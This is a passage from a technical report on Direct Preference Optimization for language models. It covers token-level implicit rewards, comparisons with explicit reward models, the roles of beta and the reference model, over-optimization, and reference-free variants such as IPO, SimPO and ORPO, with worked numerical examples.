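The sentence scores 0.336, nearly all of it from two tokens. It is tempting to read the last column as a list of the words that judges liked, but the meaning is less direct. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues treated writing as a series of decisions, each of which adds one token to the text so far. For the best policy they derived

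$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the token, and $V_t$ is the value of the text before it, which is the future reward expected under the best policy minus the penalty for departing from the reference model. A token scores well if it raises the expected reward for the whole answer. "Your" could score 0.139 only because playful sentences tend to follow it.

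When the token rewards are summed, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Of these values, only the one at the start remains, which equals β log Z(x) and depends only on the prompt. Changing the intermediate values shifts reward between tokens but changes no preference, so judgements of whole answers cannot determine how the reward divides among the tokens.

Even so, the division of the reward among tokens can look sensible. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on judgements of forum-post summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the offer from 38k for an entry-level position to 250k for a management position. The token rewards marked the two errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. The evidence is coloured text for a few examples, which the researchers call qualitative.

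The theory implies that searching for the answer with the highest reward, penalty included, is equivalent to searching for the answer to which the DPO model assigns the highest probability. Keeping five candidate summaries at each step of the search instead of one improved the win rate by 10 to 15%, with GPT-4 as judge. With more candidates, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell.

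More recent tests are less favourable to the token scores. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a DPO reward with an explicit reward model, both trained from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba. When total scores were used to pick the best of several complete solutions, the two were about equally good, with 26.3% correct for the DPO reward and 27.1% for the explicit model. The DPO reward's scores for individual steps were much less reliable. On ProcessBench, a benchmark where the task is to locate the faulty step in a mathematical solution, it scored 27.8 out of 100 and the explicit model scored 38.2.

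Their repair keeps the log-ratio, but at every point in a solution, the average log-ratio so far is trained to predict whether the final answer will be correct. This raised the ProcessBench score to 39.1, although the gain was smaller with an 8-billion-parameter model, from 42.4 to 45.6. The researchers also used the scores as extra rewards in reinforcement learning. The small model averaged 14.5% on five mathematics benchmarks when training rewarded only correct final answers, 14.0% with the DPO token rewards added, and 16.3% with the repaired ones added instead.

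The tokens that matter most can also change as training goes on. *Se-DPO* (2026) describes a version of DPO that learns how much credit to give each token. In one run, the top fifth of tokens by credit early in training overlapped with the top fifth at the end by only 33.6%.

### Comparison with explicit reward models

Given the same starting model and the same pairs, an explicit reward model differs from the implicit reward only in how it computes the score. A language model turns text into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token. An explicit reward model uses learned weights to combine the numbers in the complete answer's representation into a score. The implicit reward uses the token probabilities instead.

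Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison of the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, nearly a tie. On other datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

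The explicit reward model also produced better labels for training. Lin and colleagues took a model already trained with DPO and ran two more rounds, using either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward to label the model's new answers. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. They trained both kinds of reward on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, once on the UltraFeedback chat pairs and once on mathematics. To test changes of wording in chat, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the held-out answers or translate them into French or Spanish. The table gives the average share of pairs that each reward ranked correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

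| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same dataset, answers reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the fifth row, the implicit reward was nearly perfect on the mathematics dataset it was trained on but close to chance on another, while the explicit model did well on both. In the third row, however, the implicit reward was ten points ahead on mathematics and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage.

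The two studies partly disagree. Razin and colleagues found a gap of about ten points on held-out chat pairs, but Lin and colleagues found none. Lin and colleagues also found that the implicit reward did worse when the subject changed from summaries of forum posts to summaries of news. The weakness under changes of wording is better supported, because a controlled experiment shows it and a mechanism explains it.

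### Why wording matters so much

In the controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, marked as chosen, and four that disagreed, marked as rejected. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. The researchers then reworded the answers without changing their meaning. The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit rewards scored the reworded disagreement higher in nearly every pair and got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

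The cause is easiest to see with one-token answers. Suppose the judge prefers "Yes" to "No", and training leaves the hidden representations fixed. A training step then raises the model's internal score for "Yes", lowers the one for "No", and leaves the scores of all other words unchanged. The probabilities of "Certainly" and "Nope" can still change, because all the probabilities must add up to 1, but they change by the same factor. Their log-ratios therefore stay equal, and the implicit reward gives them the same score however long training lasts.

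An explicit reward model learns weights for the hidden representation instead. If the network represents "Certainly" much as it represents "Yes", raising the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Certainly". Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token answers, an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from the training pairs, while an explicit one succeeds if the representations are well organised.

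In longer answers, rewording can do active harm. Consider a token $a$ in some new answer and a token $b$ in a chosen training answer. When training raises the reward of the chosen answer, the effect on the new answer includes a term for each such pair of tokens. The term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p_b(a) - p_a(b) + \sum_v p_a(v)\, p_b(v)$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the places where $a$ and $b$ stand, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose that at both places the model gives "yes" 50%, "certainly" 40%, and spreads the rest thinly over many words. If both tokens are "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41. If the new answer has "certainly" where the chosen one has "yes", ρ is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49. The two words compete for the same place, so raising one pushes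 the other down. Synonyms are especially exposed to this, because each is probable where the other stands. Rejected answers have the opposite effect, so a reworded version of a rejected answer can gain reward.

The theory assumes that hidden representations stay fixed, but its predictions still held in experiments that trained the whole network. Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes of the gap by training explicit reward models on the representations at every token instead of only the last, and by training implicit reward models without a reference model. Neither change accounted for the gap. They expect that there are further causes, as the unexplained result on mathematics and code suggests.

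### Does judging require learning to write?

Before this work, a common conjecture was that the implicit reward is worse than an explicit reward model because its task is harder. An explicit reward model only has to recognise good answers, whereas a DPO model also has to produce them, which is often harder.

Razin and colleagues showed that a DPO model can judge answers perfectly and still rarely generate a correct one. Its implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ without the total probability of correct answers rising by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, that factor is about 148. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in $10^{20}$ attempts, the DPO model could judge perfectly and still find one less than once in $10^{17}$ attempts.

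The researchers confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every network. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs with a valid route as the chosen answer and an invalid one as the rejected answer. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. The same DPO models produced no valid routes when asked for them, even for the networks in their training data.

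This is one artificial task, but a single counterexample refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can judge. The experiment does not test whether the difficulty of generation makes DPO's answers worse than those of RLHF.

### A manner and its markers

When DPO is used to teach a style, the implicit reward may rely on particular tokens. Suppose the chosen answers in a dataset are warm, the rejected ones are cold, and most of the warm ones begin with "Great question". The log-ratio can fit many of these pairs through that phrase alone. The reward might then score a curt answer that opens with the phrase above a kind one that doesn't. The runaway headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues are a pure example of a model learning a marker like this.

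*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer whose style suits a request. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers that differ in features such as formality, length and technicality, with prompts that each call for one of the four. In one set, a terse and formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise legal wording, and a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. In comparisons of two answers, the explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 project scored the fitting one higher 62.7% of the time. The implicit reward of the project's DPO model, which has the same underlying architecture and size, did so 55.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The task was hard for all 24 reward models in the study, and the best reached only 70%.

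Zhou and Li compared two released models and did not train them side by side on the same pairs, so the seven-point gap may have other causes. The benchmark also does not show which words the implicit reward relied on. The agreement experiment by Razin and colleagues comes closer to showing this, but it concerns agreement with a statement, which is a position rather than a style.

Someone training a model to be warm could run a more direct check with little work by rewriting both answers in held-out pairs, so that the warm answer stays warm without its stock phrases, and computing the margins again. If the margins shrink or change sign, the reward depends on the phrases. A policy with such a reward may still sound warm, since it tends to use the phrases it was trained on. But the reward would be a poor choice for labelling other models' answers or for picking out warm answers in another language.

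## Beta and the reference model

The β and reference model chosen before training together determine how far a given set of preference pairs can change the policy. Both appear in the formula for the best policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. After training, changing β only rescales the implicit reward.

### One set of rewards, several policies

Suppose a model can answer the question about cats plainly, playfully or with an insult. The reference model gives the plain answer 90% of the time, the playful one 9% and the insulting one 1%. The judges want an abrasive comedian, so the rewards are 0 for plain, 1 for playful and 2 for insulting.

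With β = 1, the weights are 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.09 × e = 0.245 and 0.01 × e² = 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, 1.219, gives the second row of this table. The other rows use the same rewards with a smaller β.

| | Plain | Playful | Insulting | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
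| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 4.22 |

At β = 1, most of the model's replies are still plain. At β = 0.2, 94% of them are insulting, and at β = 0.1, a common setting, the figure would be 99.96%.

Comparing two answers $a$ and $b$ shows how the two controls combine:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

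The reference model gives the plain answer 90 times the probability of the insulting one, and log 90 is 4.5. The insulting answer's reward is higher by 2, so it becomes the more probable answer once 2/β exceeds 4.5, or when β falls below 0.44. An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability at every β.

In this example, no value of β makes the playful answer the most common. Its share peaks at 32% when β is near 0.44, and lowering β further mostly raises the insult's share. Someone who wants a playful model has to change the rewards or the reference model. If the judges gave the insult 0, the policy would give the playful answer 94% of the time at β = 0.2.

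### Beta and sampling temperature

Fu and Xue (2026) call β a "temperature coefficient" in *TPMM-DPO*, and other papers use similar terms. Readers could confuse this with sampling temperature, which people set when they generate text. Sampling temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so a low temperature makes probable tokens even more probable.

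Sampling temperature and β can have opposite effects. If each of the three answers is a single token, sampling from the reference model at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before they are rescaled to sum to one, and the plain answer rises from 90% to 99%. Lowering β to 0.5 cuts it to 43%, because a low β amplifies the rewards, while a low temperature amplifies differences in the model's existing probabilities. If the reference model gave every answer the same probability, β would act exactly like a temperature applied to the rewards, which explains the name.

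A user can also choose a new temperature for every request. Changing β normally requires another training run.

### Why sources disagree about beta's direction

Lambert gives the usual account in his sixth lecture, which is that a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets it move away and over-optimize. The table is consistent with this account, but Fu and Xue warn that the policy may move too far from the reference model when β is large.

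Part of the explanation is that β appears twice in the gradient. If $g$ is the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios, the strength of the push on a pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$$

The β in front makes the push stronger, and the β inside σ makes it fade sooner as the gap grows.

| Log-ratio gap | Push, β = 0.1 | Push, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
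| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

At the first step, the larger β gives a gradient five times as strong. By a gap of 10, its gradient is about eight times weaker than the smaller β's. A very short run with plain gradient descent could therefore move further with a large β, while a long run moves further with a small one. Most trainers use optimizers such as Adam, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so even the early difference largely disappears. Fu and Xue's warning is backwards as a description of where training leads.

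β determines how far the model must move from the reference to reach a given predicted preference. A predicted preference of 95% needs a margin of 2.94, which is a log-ratio gap of about 29 at β = 0.1 and about 6 at β = 0.5. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so two answers of 300 tokens each can reach a gap of 29 with an average change of about 5% in each token's probability, up in the preferred answer and down in the other. With two one-word answers, the odds between them would have to change by a factor of several trillion. The same β is therefore a much weaker restraint on short answers than on long ones.

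The notation for β is also inconsistent. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) write the weight of the KL penalty as τ and define β as 1/τ. A few lines later they divide the reward by β, which is correct only if β equals τ. Other papers write τ throughout for what this report calls β. The safest check is the loss itself. If the constant multiplies the log-ratios inside σ, a larger value means a policy closer to the reference model.

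### When one answer always wins

The three-answer example has finite rewards, but Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) objected in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO often has to fit infinite ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two answers grows without limit as the preference for one approaches certainty. If the playful answer beats the plain one in every recorded comparison, no finite gap is large enough to fit the data. Dividing an infinite gap by β leaves it infinite, so the best policy never gives the plain answer, however large β is.

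Such one-sided records are common because many datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which makes every preference look certain. Even if annotators prefer one response 80% of the time, three judgements will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF is less prone than DPO to overfitting when one response is always preferred to another, because its reward model never fits such data perfectly. Regularisation keeps the reward model's scores finite, and the KL penalty can then balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

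Their remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Its reward for an answer is the probability that a judge would prefer it to an answer drawn from the same source as the dataset. Since that reward lies between 0 and 1, the KL penalty can always balance it. With $h$ for the log-ratio as before, the resulting loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left( h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

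DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens. IPO's loss is lowest at a target gap, which is 5 for β = 0.1 and 1 for β = 0.5, and rises again if the gap widens further.

Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model gives each 50% of the time, and judges always prefer the first. Counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, the first answer beats a random draw from the reference model 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. IPO uses these win rates as rewards. They differ by 0.5, so the best IPO policy gives the first answer with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 99% for β = 0.1, 73% for β = 0.5 and 62% for β = 1. The best DPO policy gives the first answer 100% of the time for all three values of β.

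Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in a small simulation with three possible answers. The data contained one comparison for each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO converged on always giving A at every β they tried. IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large.

The objection is mathematically sound, but it applies to the end of a very long run on a model whose probabilities can each move freely. A real run usually stops after one or a few passes through the data, and conflicting labels on similar prompts limit how large the gaps grow. In the experiments with language models described below, β clearly affected how far DPO moved the policy.

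*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss restrains the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but does not keep each probability near its reference value. Like DPO's loss, it stays the same if both log-ratios fall by the same amount.

Values of β also don't transfer between versions of IPO. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) multiplies the log-ratios by β and sets the target at 1, so its target gap is 1/β, twice the original gap for the same β.

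### Over-optimization

Over-optimization means training past the point where a higher learned reward still corresponds to better answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it in RLHF by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimized against it, and tracked the gold score.

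DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and generates no new answers during training, so it was not obvious that it would also overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that it did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of forum-post summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

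Win rates rose, peaked and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. When β was small, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost at once. IPO drifted less than DPO at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula from the RLHF study, writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence:

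$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well, however, so the evidence for a hump is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. To find the peak win rate, a trainer therefore has to generate answers at several points in the run and have someone judge them.

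Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trace the problem to the preference pairs, which leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose one judge prefers a plain answer about cats to a playful one, another prefers the reverse, and nobody has judged an insulting one. If the reference model gives all three answers the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives the plain and playful answers equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% reaches this minimum, but so does one that gives each of them 1% and the insulting answer 98%. Changing β does not help, because both policies reach the minimum at every β.

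In PPO, the KL penalty applies to answers that the policy has just written, so the penalty would increase if the policy suddenly began writing insults. The DPO loss has no such term and depends only on the answers in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi's Hybrid Preference Optimization adds one by sampling answers from the current policy and penalising their KL divergence from the reference model. The drawback is that the policy has to write answers during training.

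Over-optimization is still a problem. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. With DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose over the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best one.

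PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the model on each one, using a slightly modified DPO loss. To write an answer, it combines the resulting models by taking essentially the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model accidentally gives a strange answer a high probability, that answer stays improbable unless the others do the same. The table compares PEPO with two earlier remedies, χ²PO, which uses a stronger penalty than KL, and DPO with an added SFT term. It shows each method's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, at its best point in training.

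| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

With two or three models in the ensemble, PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed level. Generation is slower, since every model in the ensemble has to run. The proof behind the "provably" in the title covers only a table of separate prompts and answers, and it requires a number of models that grows with the size of the table. For one prompt with ten possible answers and 95% confidence, the formula in the theorem requires 27 models. The experiments support PEPO as a practical method, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the version the researchers ran.

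### Choosing a value for beta

Beta is still usually set to 0.1, the value used in Zephyr, most of the original DPO experiments, and Fu and Xue's 2026 work, but 0.1 may not be the best value for a particular dataset.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested different values of β by training two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 generally improved as β fell, until the constraint became too weak and scores dropped. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern with summaries.

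The best β also depends on the number of training steps and the learning rate. In the summary experiments, the KL divergence kept growing through the epoch at a fixed β, so halving the number of steps also keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In the three-answer example, the best policy at β = 0.1 puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Trained models can remain more moderate at the same β because training stops long before they reach the best policy. Someone who lowers β may therefore also need to shorten the run or reduce the learning rate.

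Lambert notes that some reinforcement learning runs adjust the strength of the KL penalty during training, whereas standard DPO fixes β in advance. A variant called β-DPO, which Yuan and colleagues mention, instead varies β according to the quality of the data. It makes sense to trust clean pairs more than doubtful ones, but how well this works depends on how accurately the method measures quality.

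### Why the reference model is usually the SFT model

DPO takes the SFT model as its reference, following RLHF, whose penalty discourages departures from that model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had a further reason for this choice. In their standard procedure, the reference model writes both answers to each prompt and people then compare them, so the pairs consist of answers the model might give.

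Many people reuse a public dataset whose answers came from other models. If the model that wrote the answers is available, Rafailov and colleagues use it as the reference model. If not, they fine-tune a model on the chosen answers with SFT and use that. This brings the reference model closer to the source of the data.

The SFT step can also affect what DPO achieves. In the three-answer example, no β could make the policy mostly playful. Suppose the trainer first runs SFT on some playful answers, so that the reference model becomes 50% plain, 49% playful and 1% insulting. With the judges' rewards unchanged and β = 1, the best policy is now 70% playful, 26% plain and 4% insulting, and it remains close to its reference model.

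A mismatch between the data and the reference model causes problems. Raheja and Pochhi note that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for answers that the reference model gives very little probability. Some methods also lose their theoretical guarantees. χ²PO, for example, assumes that the reference model generated the answers, but UltraFeedback's answers came from many models, including GPT-4. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO's advantage over χ²PO and the SFT variant narrowed in a synthetic test where the reference model generated the answers. Still, Zephyr learned a good deal from UltraFeedback, so DPO can work despite a mismatch.

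### When the reference model favours the rejected answer

Yuan and colleagues argue that DPO handles pairs badly when the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, as it did for one pair in the earlier worked example. In a case they give with β = 1, the chosen answer's log-probability is 3 lower than the rejected one's under the reference model and 1 lower under the policy. The log-ratio gap is then 2, and the pair's weight has dropped to 0.12. Training on the pair has nearly stopped, although the policy still gives the rejected answer almost three times the probability of the chosen one. They call this "premature satisfaction".

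Their fix changes one term. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. DPO's margin is $\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, and their Hybrid-DPO uses

$$\beta\big(\Delta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The loss is the same as DPO's when the reference model favours the chosen answer. When the reference model favours the rejected answer, the loss treats the two as equally probable under it, so training keeps pushing until the policy itself favours the chosen answer. This change gave an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO's scores on two general instruction tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

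DPO's behaviour here may not be a fault. In the three-answer example with β = 1, judges prefer the playful answer to the plain one, but the best policy still gives the plain answer nearly four times as often. The KL penalty is meant to have this effect, since it keeps the policy close to the reference model. A difference in log-probability can also reflect length more than quality. Still, the result shows that a stronger push helps on these benchmarks, which fits the evidence that the best β is often small.

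Even a better reference model often favours the rejected answer. Yuan and colleagues measured $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ on UltraFeedback for the base, SFT, and preference-trained versions of Llama 3 8B. The preference-trained model favoured the rejected answer least often, but still did so in about 45% of pairs.

### Updating the reference model during training

The reference model doesn't have to stay fixed, and Fu and Xue describe several ways to change it during training. TR-DPO either gradually blends some of the policy's parameters into the reference model or periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. sDPO divides the dataset into parts and uses the policy trained on each part as the reference model for the next. Iterative DPO updates the reference model in the same way after each round, and also uses the current policy to generate new answers for a judge to compare.

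Replacing the reference model sets every margin back to zero, so pairs that had nearly stopped contributing regain their full weight. The formula for the best policy shows the cumulative effect. If each round reaches its best policy and the rewards stay the same, the policy after $k$ rounds is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference model. Two rounds at β = 1 have the same result as one round at β = 0.5, and five rounds have the same result as one at β = 0.2. The three-answer model would go from 6% insults after the first round to 94% after the fifth, although each round on its own used a cautious setting.

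TR-DPO is, surprisingly, meant to reduce over-optimization. According to Liu and colleagues, it uses a moving reference model because answers tend to get worse as the policy moves away from a fixed one. Updating the reference keeps it close to the policy, but closeness to a recent copy of the policy doesn't guarantee closeness to the original model. The updated reference may also carry forward the copy's mistakes.

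Fu and Xue ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, with a reward model as the judge and 10% of the labels deliberately reversed. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They then built each new reference model from a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, and learned the averaging weights from the preference pairs. When nothing kept these weights spread out, they concentrated on one policy, and the final model beat the SFT model 63.0% of the time. Spreading them moderately raised this to 68.4%, but spreading them almost evenly brought it back to 64.8%. These results come from one small model, and both the changing reference model and the new answers in each round may have contributed to the decline.

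### Training without a reference model

Several methods drop the reference model. One reason is that DPO's implicit reward is based on a log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, while generation depends only on the policy's own probabilities. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that, after DPO, those probabilities rank the two answers in the same order as the implicit reward only about half the time.

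Removing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the DPO loss would leave a comparison of raw log-probabilities, which favours short answers. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and the rejected one has 50 tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −90 and −50, so the chosen answer looks far worse, although its tokens are slightly more probable on average. In DPO, subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities largely deals with this. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) divides by length instead:

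$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is the target margin by which the chosen answer should win. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the averages in the example give 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.69. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the averages differ by 0.5. SimPO's β controls how quickly the weight falls as the difference in averages grows and, unlike DPO's β, has no connection to a KL penalty.

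Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) uses an SFT term in place of the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)} \right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{1 - \pi(y \mid x)}$$

The first term in ORPO's loss raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the second increases that probability relative to the rejected answer's. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Because the loss includes SFT, ORPO combines imitation and preference training in a single stage.

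Neither ORPO nor SimPO fully replaces the reference model. ORPO ties the policy to the chosen answers, and SimPO has no term that ties it to any earlier model. SimPO does avoid the runaway training of the "unlikelihood" baseline, because its gradient shrinks once the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. But if the starting model has a useful habit that the pairs don't show, neither loss has a term that preserves it.

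Yuan and colleagues report that reference-free methods often score higher than DPO, but that removing the reference model makes training markedly less robust. They try to get both benefits with a method that uses the reference model for some pairs and ignores it for others. Lambert doubts that such choices deserve so much attention, and considers the loss far less important than the base model and the data.

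## Whether DPO does the same thing as reinforcement learning from human feedback

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a way to optimize the same objective as RLHF. They claimed that, under ideal conditions, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is the one RLHF would produce by fitting a reward model and then optimizing against it. Their derivation doesn't show that the two methods go through the same policies during training, or that they give equally good models when training stops early.

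The claim rests on four premises:

- The judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The network can represent the best policy.
- The preference pairs cover the relevant answers.
- Training finds the lowest loss.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF both reach the best policy under such ideal conditions, provided the reward model can represent the true reward. In practice, any of these assumptions can fail.

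### When judges do not follow Bradley-Terry

RLHF's reward model makes the same assumption about judges as DPO does, so when that assumption is wrong, both methods usually do worse. Raheja and Pochhi explain that circular preferences arise when judges compare different pairs on different qualities. Judges might prefer A to B because it is funnier, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is shorter. If the three preferences are equally strong and the three pairs equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, and both methods leave the reference model unchanged.

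DPO and RLHF diverge when one answer wins every recorded comparison. The IPO paper argues that RLHF's reward model tends to keep the gap between the answers' scores finite, while DPO keeps widening it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence also requires the best RLHF policy to give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, and they conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimize different objectives.

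A small calculation suggests that the condition is unnecessary. Suppose judges prefer one answer to another 73% of the time (a reward difference of 1), the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability 3 lower than the other's, and β is 0.5. The optimal RLHF policy changes this difference from −3 to −3 + 1/0.5 = −1. If the dataset records the judges' choices in the same proportion, the DPO loss is also lowest at −1. Both methods still leave the less preferred answer more probable, and by the same amount. They differ only if the same answer wins every time in the dataset. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF favours the less preferred answer in such cases and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Their criticism therefore applies to the objective that both methods share.

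### When the network cannot represent the best policy

A real network can't set the probability of every answer independently. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) worked out what DPO does under this constraint.

Every setting of the parameters defines an implicit reward for each answer. The rewards that the network can express form a surface inside the much larger space of all possible rewards. If the true reward lies on this surface, DPO finds it, given enough data. If not, DPO finds the point on the surface that minimises

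$$\sum_{(y,\,y')} n(y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y,y') \,\|\, p_\pi(y,y')\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the two answers appear as a pair in the dataset, $p^*$ is the true chance that judges prefer the first, and $p_\pi$ is the chance implied by the policy's implicit reward. DPO performs a projection: it picks the expressible reward nearest to the true one. Which reward is nearest depends on the counts, because a pair that appears ten times as often has ten times the weight. An estimator is "misspecified" if no setting of its parameters can match the process behind the data.

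The paper's smallest example has one prompt, one adjustable parameter θ, and three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, and starts at θ = 0, where each answer has probability 1/3. Raising B relative to C therefore lowers A relative to C.

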